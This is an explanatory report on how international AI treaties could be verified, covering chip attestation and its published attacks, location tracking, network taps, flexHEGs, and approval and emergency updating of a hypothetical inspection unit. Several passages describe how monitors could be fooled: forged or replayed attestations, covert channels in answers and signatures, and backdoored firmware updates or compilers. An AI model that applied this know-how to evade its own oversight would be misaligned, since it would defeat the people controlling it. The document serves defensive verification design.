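The signing keys raise a different problem if the United States is the inspected state. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from working together to produce valid attestations for a fake device. Chinese inspectors at an American data centre would be relying on certificates from a company under American law. American inspectors at a Chinese data centre would worry less about the certificates, though their hosts would be more concerned about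 what else the chip does.

### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware that produces or protects attestation reports:

| Finding | What it showed | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Extraction of secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, with consequences for Nvidia's attestation | Physical access and control of the operating system |
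| Fabricked, April 2026 | Forged attestation reports on AMD systems | Control of the server's software only |
| Diversion of attested connections, July 2026 | A verifier can check a genuine server but end up connected to another machine | Ability to redirect the connection to a compromised machine |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Replay of old encrypted data on Intel and AMD systems | Control of the server and an added device on its memory |

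Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech developed the TEE.fail attack. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as cheap and simple, and says the attack itself takes three minutes. The researchers told SecurityWeek that an attacker could use the stolen attestation keys to run AI workloads without the protections Nvidia's confidential computing is supposed to provide. For inspectors, this would be worse than a chip that stopped reporting, because the reports would still look valid.

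Intel (2025) responded that its protections are still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. That position is defensible for a cloud service, whose customers can assume that the provider's staff are probably not adding devices to the memory. Under a treaty, however, the inspected state owns the building and employs the staff, so it already has the access that makes TEE.fail and the attack reported in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) sound hard to carry out.

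Guards and seals would help against an added device, but not against the Fabricked attack. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers at ETH Zurich carried out the attack using only software, with a 100% success rate. AMD's customers could install a fix for a flaw like this, but inspectors would also have to reconsider the reports they had already accepted.

The July finding concerns the connection between the verifier and the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's report while the verifier's data went to another machine. An inspector could similarly receive a valid report from one server and believe it described the server next to it.

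Accidental failures would be a problem too. If 100,000 chips each report once a day and one report in 100,000 fails this way, inspectors would get one false alarm a day on average. The Trusted Computing Group worries that a bad signal could wrongly condemn equipment worth millions.

### The H20 and the American location bills

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 AI chip and to submit supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator does not seem to have published technical evidence of one.

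China could buy H20 chips and take them apart, but its regulator still asked Nvidia for documents. The regulator may have wanted to put pressure on the company, though the request also makes technical sense for a chip that nobody can inspect completely.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and location signals from the chips. Here "attestations" means statements by a company, not signed reports from chips.

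With location signals, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key and puts it in a device near the server. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that ordinary attestation doesn't supply a location.

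The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this. If Foster is right, the Chinese regulator was correct that such functions were feasible, but the H20 did not necessarily have them.

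The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill forbids backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as *requiring* a mechanism such as a kill switch. That would not by itself stop a company from building one, and a Chinese official would probably notice this.

By July 2026 the bill was one of three chip measures expected to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described their inclusion as possible. Nvidia has meanwhile acted on its own. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

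These measures enforce one country's export rules. Treaty inspectors might want much the same information, but the states they asked would already have seen a rival propose collecting it for a different purpose.

### Three places to put the instrument

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that functions built into the AI chip could offer the most complete view of what the chip does and eventually leave the smallest margins of error. Many chips already have some of these functions because ordinary customers want them for security. However, inspectors must trust the supplier, and states may have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure.

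Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, add a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, want it to support claims about a chip's future behaviour as well as its past. It could therefore enforce rules as well as report violations.

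Enforcement makes a flexHEG more useful but more alarming to its host. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one bloc could exploit a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. A government that suspected the H20 of having a kill switch would be hard to persuade to install a processor that openly could stop its chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a version whose enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering, so a false alarm could be expensive.

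In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes leaving the AI chips alone and monitoring the fibre that connects a group of servers to the outside. When a user sends a question to an AI model, a network tap copies the question and the answer along with all the other traffic, hashes the data in blocks, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the inspected state the same signal, so the state can recompute the hashes and confirm that only the hashes have left. DeRoller and colleagues similarly gave an operator and the IAEA the same neutron pulses.

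The state keeps the underlying data. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the state brings the matching data into a sealed room on site. The state, the inspectors and a third party each have computers there that check the data against the hashes and repeat the AI computation. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree. If 300 random checks find no problem, the inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is.

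The repeated answer has to match the original exactly, since any tolerance would leave room for hidden messages. An exact match is hard to achieve because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. Cankaya proposes that the state record the details that determine this order, including the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled together.

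Repeating the calculation may need a fast AI chip that the inspectors don't trust. In Cankaya's design, a much simpler computer gives this chip the calculation but not the result that the state claimed, so a compromised chip cannot just copy that result. The simple computer then compares the two results, and only that computer has to be secure.

Cankaya wants monitoring to cost less than 10% of the price of the AI hardware, preferably less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. The design works better for serving models to users than for training them, because a few hundred chips can serve a model and need only a modest outside connection. A large training run moves far more data among its chips, so inspectors would have to enclose the whole cluster or monitor much faster internal links.

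The state could also try to send data around the tap, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second. In the sealed room, where the inspectors' computers handle the state's model and customer data, even a few bits could matter. One of those computers could leak a bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because everyone would notice the disagreement. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on how many such faults to allow before investigating.

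### Must both sides trust any chip?

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build complex processors that two rival powers can both trust. In one demonstration, researchers hid a malicious function in a chip by changing how its silicon was chemically treated, without adding circuits or changing the layout. Such a change is very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also argues that thirty years of work on nuclear verification produced nothing mutually trusted beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya would instead have each side use computers it trusts, and limit the parts both must trust to ones they can inspect, such as glass splitters and one-way optical links.

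Aarne and Petrie think a shared processor design is achievable with enough time and political will. They concede that existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough, because companies rush to release chips and buyers cannot easily judge how secure the chips are. They would prefer that rivals design a processor together and justify every choice in detail, which would make a backdoor hard to insert. Open projects such as OpenTitan, a design for a security chip, offer a starting point. Joint review would not catch a change made secretly in the factory, so they also want international oversight of production.

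If rivals cannot cooperate that closely, Aarne and Petrie suggest two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that must produce matching outputs. Despite the dispute, this is close to Cankaya's position, because both designs compare the work of computers that the two sides trust separately. The flexHEG version makes the comparison inside the device, so both sides must trust the enclosure that protects it. Cankaya's version makes it at the edge of a group of servers and in a guarded room.

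The best objection to Cankaya's design is that it moves the difficulty from the chip to the building. At every site, somebody has to watch who enters, check the cables, listen for radio signals and protect the sealed room. Each side also still needs computers it can trust, and Cankaya admits that even those are not easy to secure against software attacks. Many states cannot make their own chips, so they would have to use another country's or rely on the rival blocs not to collude.

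Even so, Cankaya's case is stronger if governments want an agreement soon. International inspectors have decades of experience with guarded rooms, sealed cables and shared signals, but none with a processor that the US and Chinese governments both accept. It is less clear which case is stronger for large training runs, because the most important traffic may never leave the cluster.

### What exists in late 2026

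| Mechanism | Position |
|---|---|
| Attestation by AI chips and main processors | Deployed commercially, on Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips among others |
| Checks on chip location | Nvidia has announced a requirement for some cloud providers; the US bill is pending |
| Exact repetition of an AI computation | Cankaya has a proof of concept on a small model, Qwen3 4B |
| Network taps | Commercial taps are in use; the version for rival states still needs engineering and adversarial testing |
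| Filters that remove hidden signals from network traffic | Researchers have built one from a programmable switch, but nobody has built the hardwired version Cankaya wants |
| FlexHEGs | Proposed, with some existing security components to build on |
| Sealed rooms for repeating rivals' AI workloads | Proposed |

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one form of flexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Two years later, nobody seems to have published a test of a complete device against the kind of attacker expected under a treaty.

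Network taps have the longest commercial record. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. But a stock exchange installs taps on its own network and wants them to work, whereas the owner of the building where Cankaya's taps would be installed might want them to fail. Cankaya still lists how to install the taps securely and how to power them as open questions.

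## Taking an attestation tool through approval, use and updates

A hypothetical attestation tool could be a sealed unit in a data centre that collects signed reports from the AI chips and shows inspectors only "within limit" or "not within limit". Nobody has built it, and as of December 2026 no international body exists that could approve it. The nearest real proposal may be the "Secure Gateway Device" in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a schematic design for taps on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. That device would record traffic for later checking, whereas the hypothetical unit would rely on what the chips report about themselves.

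Suppose the site has 20,000 chips, and an agreement forbids linking more than 128 of them together at full speed. Each chip's signed report lists the other chips it can reach at that speed. The limit is meant to slow forbidden training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that, 128 chips would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ operations, while all 20,000 together would need about 35 hours.

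### A draft approval file

The unit's approval file would do the job of an entry on the OPCW's list. A first draft might look like this:

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To show whether more than 128 AI chips at a declared site are linked at full speed |
| Permitted outputs | One signed answer a day, at noon: "within limit" or "not within limit" |
| Forbidden functions | Radio, microphones, commands to the AI chips, any connection except the cable that brings in the reports and a one-way link out, and storage of reports for more than 24 hours |
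| Test evidence | Correct answers on 10,000 sets of simulated reports; failure by two teams of five specialists, each with the full design and 500 hours, to open the unit unnoticed |
| Reference values | Hashes of the approved firmware for the unit and for each type of AI chip, signed by the secretariat and two rival national laboratories |
| Custody | Inspectors choose the unit at random from a jointly sealed stock; afterwards neither side may be alone with it |
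| Rights of the inspected state | To take apart a spare from the same stock, examine the source code, watch all maintenance and see each answer before it leaves |

The tests use specific numbers so that a sceptical government can repeat them. A unit that gets all 10,000 sets right probably errs on fewer than 0.03% of such sets, which at one answer a day means fewer than about one error every nine years. Unlike the OPCW's 150-hour criterion for seals, the break-in test specifies the number of attackers and what they know. Neither test would reveal firmware that misbehaves only when it detects a real data centre.

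Broken chips would also cause false alarms. If 1% of the 20,000 chips are out of service, the unit is missing 200 reports, and inspectors could not rule out that those 200 chips are linked to one another elsewhere. The unit would have to output "not within limit" whenever more than, say, 100 reports are missing, so this operator would set off an alarm every day. Inspectors could visit, confirm that the chips are broken and remove them from the register. The members could also permit a third output, "no result", which would be more accurate but would reveal to foreign inspectors when much of the site is down.

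The rate of answers matters as well as their wording, because malicious firmware could encode a secret in the sequence of answers. A 256-bit encryption key would take 256 days to leak at one answer a day, and just over four minutes at one a second. At the daily rate, people would also notice the many false alarms in the sequence. Firmware could hide the secret better in digital signatures, because many signature schemes allow several valid signatures for the same message, and the choice among them can carry information. The file should require a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

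The unit is banned from sending commands to the AI chips, so it can't enforce rules as a flexHEG could. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Leaving enforcement out is simpler and removes one of the host's concerns.

The inspected state's right to see each answer before it leaves also has a drawback, because an operator who sees "not within limit" on the screen could cut the power. The file would have to list a missing answer as a reason for an immediate visit.

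### Who decides on a change

The OPCW's route to approval depends on the wording of old entries. A new body could assign decisions according to what changes for the inspected state:

| What changes | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can learn | Adding "no result"; answering every hour instead of every day | All members |
| The specification, but not what inspectors can learn | Tolerating 120 missing reports instead of 100; a new signature scheme | A smaller council, after comments |
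| Only the version | A new power supply; a corrected programming error | The secretariat, after notice |

This would have reversed the OPCW's treatment of its two odd cases. The temperature logger recorded nothing about the inspected state, so it would have needed at most a council decision. The AirTag, which can reveal where something is, would have gone to all the members.

It is not obvious which row applies to a firmware change. A 40-line change that the secretariat describes as a correction could also add a disclosure. The secretariat would have to propose the category, and it would always be tempted to choose the quickest. The members could let any three states send a disputed change to the council. Requiring three would prevent the inspected state from sending every change there on its own.

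The IAEA Secretariat, by contrast, largely makes such choices itself. It does so partly because they require technical judgement and secrecy, which would matter here too. Speed also matters more for AI than for chemistry. Uppsala University (2026) contrasts the Chemical Weapons Convention's protocols of 1997, which largely still hold, with AI capabilities that change every 6 to 24 months. If the members had needed 17 months to approve the unit, as the OPCW's members did for the temperature logger, a new generation of chips might have arrived before inspectors could read reports from the old one.

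The case for a vote is that the unit would sit among some of a country's most valuable secrets. A government that has voted for a disclosure also has a weaker excuse for refusing to let the unit in. The IAEA Secretariat's discretion is easier to accept because, under ordinary practice, a state can refuse to have a camera installed. An AI agreement that depended on the unit could hardly let its members refuse it.

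These arguments are about different decisions, so a new body can accept both. Governments can decide whether foreigners may learn that a site has exceeded 128 linked chips, but specialists should judge whether a particular device reveals only that.

### What the draft treaties leave open

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body chooses and updates the methods for checking how states use their chips. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, sits above this body, and either country can veto the body's decisions. Either could therefore block a change to an instrument used to inspect it. Perhaps neither country would sign without that power, but it would be a serious problem if the instrument needed an urgent correction.

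The draft does have an emergency procedure, under which the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The procedure does not cover equipment. The articles on the treaty's institutions and on monitoring chips also contain no procedure for specifying or testing devices, and they give the inspected state no right to examine them. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes and want the technical body to have flexibility because AI changes so fast.

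Other proposals concentrate on whether verification is possible. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines narrow-purpose verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and expect mutually acceptable arrangements to need further research and testing. No treaty draft or institutional proposal from 2025 or 2026 seems to include an equipment approval procedure comparable to the OPCW's.

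### A flaw that cannot wait 90 days

Suppose a researcher finds a firmware error that makes the unit sometimes skip checking the fresh random number in a chip's report. The operator could link all 20,000 chips and feed the unit last week's reports, and the unit would still output "within limit".

If the new body had copied the OPCW's route for revised specifications, the correction would need 60 days for comments, a council decision and 30 days' notice. That is at least 90 days, long enough for 62 consecutive forbidden training runs. If the council met every four months, waiting for a meeting would add two months on average. The OPCW's 2003 decision has no separate track for emergencies, only a request that the process finish "in an expeditious manner".

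A correction that didn't change the specification would need only the 30 days' notice, but a site with 20,000 chips could complete 20 forbidden runs in that time. How long a gap inspectors can tolerate depends on the number of chips at the site. A forbidden run would take 35 hours with 20,000 chips but 29 days with 1,000, so a delay of a week or two might be acceptable at the smaller site.

### Installing the correction first

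The secretariat could install the correction at once and let the council review it within 30 days, as in Scher and colleagues' procedure for training limits. Under that procedure, the old limit comes back into force if the council rejects the new one. Going back to the old firmware would bring back the flaw, so if the council rejects a correction, the unit should go out of service instead.

An attacker could also get malicious code into a facility by presenting it as an urgent correction. In 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that attackers had inserted a backdoor into updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network software. SolarWinds had signed the updates itself, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. A dishonest secretariat, or a dishonest supplier to an honest one, could add a backdoor to the unit in the same way while the inspected state's specialists were under pressure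 to finish. The file could limit emergency corrections to changes that do not affect the outputs, connections or storage, and require that the state receive the source code before the correction is installed.

Showing the state the corrected code also reveals the flaw, because a specialist can compare the old code with the new. If the state receives the code three days before inspectors install it, a dishonest operator has those three days to exploit the flaw. The inspectors need some other check in place before they hand over the code.

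### Switching off the unit or the chips

Suspending only the unit would reward the inspected state for finding or inventing a flaw, because its chips would keep running unmonitored.

Scher and colleagues' draft instead requires states to power off the chips if the technical body decides that its methods no longer give enough assurance. By their figures, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 20,000 would cost about $625 million. If the chips last four years, each idle day wastes about $430,000 of their value, and 90 days waste about $39 million, before counting lost business. A rival could exploit this requirement by finding a flaw, keeping it secret for a year, and announcing it in the week when a shutdown would do the most harm.

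David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres start up again. On this view, a shutdown after a tool fails is a return to the starting point, and states should not treat it as a punishment. That may be right in principle, but a company losing $430,000 a day will probably still see the shutdown as a punishment.

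### Sending inspectors instead

A fallback method the members have already approved could keep the site running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready.

At the imaginary site, inspectors would look at the cables on 2,500 servers, each with eight chips. At two minutes per server, four inspectors would need about 21 hours. That leaves 14 of the 35 hours for travel, so they would have to be based nearby. Once they had unplugged and sealed the fast links between permitted groups, the data centre could go on serving customers while the laboratories worked on the correction.

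Four people can do this in a day, but the main reason to use the unit is that inspectors walking past 2,500 servers see far more than the one answer a day it gives. Inspectors would also have to return whenever the operator wanted to move a cable, and a country may have hundreds of sites.

The same difference in access makes the fallback open to abuse. A government could invent a flaw in the unit to get its people into a rival's data centre. The operator might break the unit if it thought tired inspectors would be easier to fool. The members should therefore approve the fallback in the same vote as the unit, including what inspectors may see, and make it at least as strict as the unit.

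The fallback should also not depend on the same evidence as the unit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, including network taps, power meters and whistleblower programmes. Old chip reports do not affect a power meter's readings, but it would be hard to tell forbidden training from permitted work with a meter alone.

### Building the program more than once

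Reproducible builds would let the inspected state check a correction without trusting whoever compiled it. Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler may record the time, the name of a folder or the order in which it read the source. In a reproducible build, the developers remove these differences, so anyone with the same source and tools gets an identical file, with the same hash.

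For the unit, it would work like this:

1. The secretariat gives both national laboratories the source code and an exact list of the tools.
2. Each laboratory reads the changes and compiles the program on its own computers.
3. The laboratories and the secretariat compare hashes. If they match, all three sign the result.
4. After installation, both sides copy the program directly from the unit's memory chip, hash it on their own computers and compare the result with the signed hash.

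This would have caught the SolarWinds attack. The attackers inserted their code while the company's servers were building the program, so an independent build from the company's source would have produced a different file. The laboratories still have to read the source for flaws. They can do that in a few days for a 40-line correction, but not for a completely new program.

The compiler could also be compromised. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor into a program whose source is clean. It can also insert the code that does this into new versions of itself. The laboratories can test for this by compiling the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is not compromised and the build is reproducible, the final file should exactly match the suspect compiler's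 executable.

A state that wanted to delay a correction could falsely report a mismatch. The others can counter this by requiring it to hand over the file it built, so that they can find the bytes that differ. A state could more plausibly claim that it needs longer to read the code, which would sometimes be true.

### Expiry dates and objections

Aarne and Petrie suggest a different way to keep firmware up to date on flexHEGs. A small group of major states or blocs would have to sign each update, which would expire after perhaps three months. If they could not agree on a new update, a majority could extend the old one. Without that option, any signatory could threaten to let every device in the world lock down by refusing to sign.

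Aarne and Petrie point out several ways to cheat. With only three signatories, two could refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. A state could also delay installing an update until its rivals had installed theirs. To prevent secret double signing, they suggest keeping each signatory's key in a device that numbers everything it signs.

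When a flexHEG's firmware expires, its owner loses the use of a chip and so has a strong reason to want an agreement. If the inspection unit's firmware expires, though, the inspectors lose their instrument, and the operator may welcome that. An objection can also leave the inspectors without the instrument. A state could raise one on the last day of the notice period, with technical questions that would take a month to answer.

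The simplest protection is to separate the objection from the monitoring. A state may object to a correction for as long as it likes, but inspectors check the cables in the meantime. For the imaginary site, the whole response might run as follows:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The secretariat announces that the unit needs a correction, without describing the flaw, and sends the inspectors in |
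| Hour 24 | The inspectors finish sealing the cables; both laboratories receive the source code |
| Day 5 | The laboratories sign the correction, and the inspectors install it with the state watching |
| Day 6 | The unit gives its first new answer, and the inspectors remove their seals |
| Day 35 | The council approves the correction, or the unit goes out of service and the inspectors return |

These times are guesses. Reading the code is the step most likely to overrun, perhaps taking four weeks instead of four days. Even then, the agreement would be monitored, though the delay would mean extra work for the inspectors and inconvenience for the operator.

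### Withdrawing trust from a chip

The unit also depends on products made by others. If someone steals the signing keys of 5,000 of the AI chips, the chip manufacturer will revoke the keys' certificates, and the unit should stop accepting reports from those chips. It would then be missing 5,000 reports, so its result would be "not within limit".

A chip manufacturer, or a government with power over it, could therefore set off an alarm at a rival country's data centre by revoking valid certificates. The secretariat should load revocations into the unit itself after seeing some evidence. That takes time, but four inspectors could check the cables of those 5,000 chips in about five hours.

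Inspectors would also want to know whether the site had exceeded the limit before anyone noticed the theft. The draft file doesn't let them check this, because the unit deletes reports after 24 hours to protect the operator. A better version would let the inspected state keep the reports while the unit kept only their hashes, as in Cankaya's network tap. The state could then feed the old reports into a corrected unit, and the hashes would show whether the state had changed any. This would work for the flaw in the unit's firmware but not for stolen keys, since a thief's forged reports would also have matching hashes.

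A government may need months to fix a security flaw, even when it wants to act quickly and nobody gains from delay. Researchers told Estonia at the end of August 2017 that a flaw in the chips on its identity cards could let someone work out the private keys. The government prepared a remote update and suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards in early November, after the cards had stayed in use for two months with a known weakness.

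### Who could test the unit

Rival national laboratories would have the strongest attackers and the best reasons to search hard for flaws. But a laboratory that found one might keep it secret so that its own country could use it to cheat later. If the United States and China both use the unit, the same flaw would let either of them cheat, so that laboratory would have to worry that the other side had found it too.

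In a shared laboratory, each side could watch the other work. The data centre that Harack and colleagues want both sides to check might be a suitable place for one. But no intelligence agency will demonstrate its best methods of attack in front of a rival, so the two sides should probably do the agreed tests together and their secret tests in their own facilities.

Staff would be expensive either way. According to Uppsala University, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Thirty people at the engineers' rates would cost $15 million to $90 million a year, although specialists in breaking into hardware may cost less. Feasibility is another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level includes attestation and destructive testing of hardware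 samples. The scheme's developers call the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Governments and companies already use two certification schemes that might seem to make separate approval unnecessary. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, with seven levels of assurance. Some 30 countries, including the United States but not China or Russia, recognise one another's certificates. Unless members have agreed on a common profile for that type of product, automatic recognition generally stops at level 2, which tests resistance only to attackers with basic skills. A member can also decline to recognise a certificate if the product will protect classified information.

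FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware and software, and the United States and Canada run its validation programme together. At the highest of its four levels, a device must detect attempts to get through its enclosure from any direction and respond by erasing its keys. The unit needs much the same protection, but China is unlikely to accept an American certificate as proof of it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Validation would not reveal such a weakness, because it only tests whether a device follows the standard.

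Both schemes are also slow. A Common Criteria evaluation commonly takes from six months to well over a year, and manufacturers have often waited more than a year for a FIPS certificate. Each certificate covers a particular version, so after an urgent correction inspectors would have to choose between a certified unit with a known flaw and a corrected unit without a certificate. Certification doesn't guarantee security either, since the chips in Estonia's identity cards had a security flaw despite passing a Common Criteria evaluation well above level 2.

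The schemes could still be useful for parts of the unit, such as the chip that holds its signing key. China's standard for cryptographic devices and FIPS 140-3 both draw on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, but China's relies on Chinese algorithms. American and Chinese laboratories might therefore agree fairly quickly on how to test an enclosure by attacking it, but take much longer to agree on which country's algorithms to use inside it.

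Two rival laboratories could begin testing before there is a treaty. Scher and colleagues, relying on estimates from 2024, expect on-chip mechanisms that could withstand covert attacks by a state to take two to five years to develop. During that time, both laboratories could try to break into the same device and compare the findings they are willing to share.
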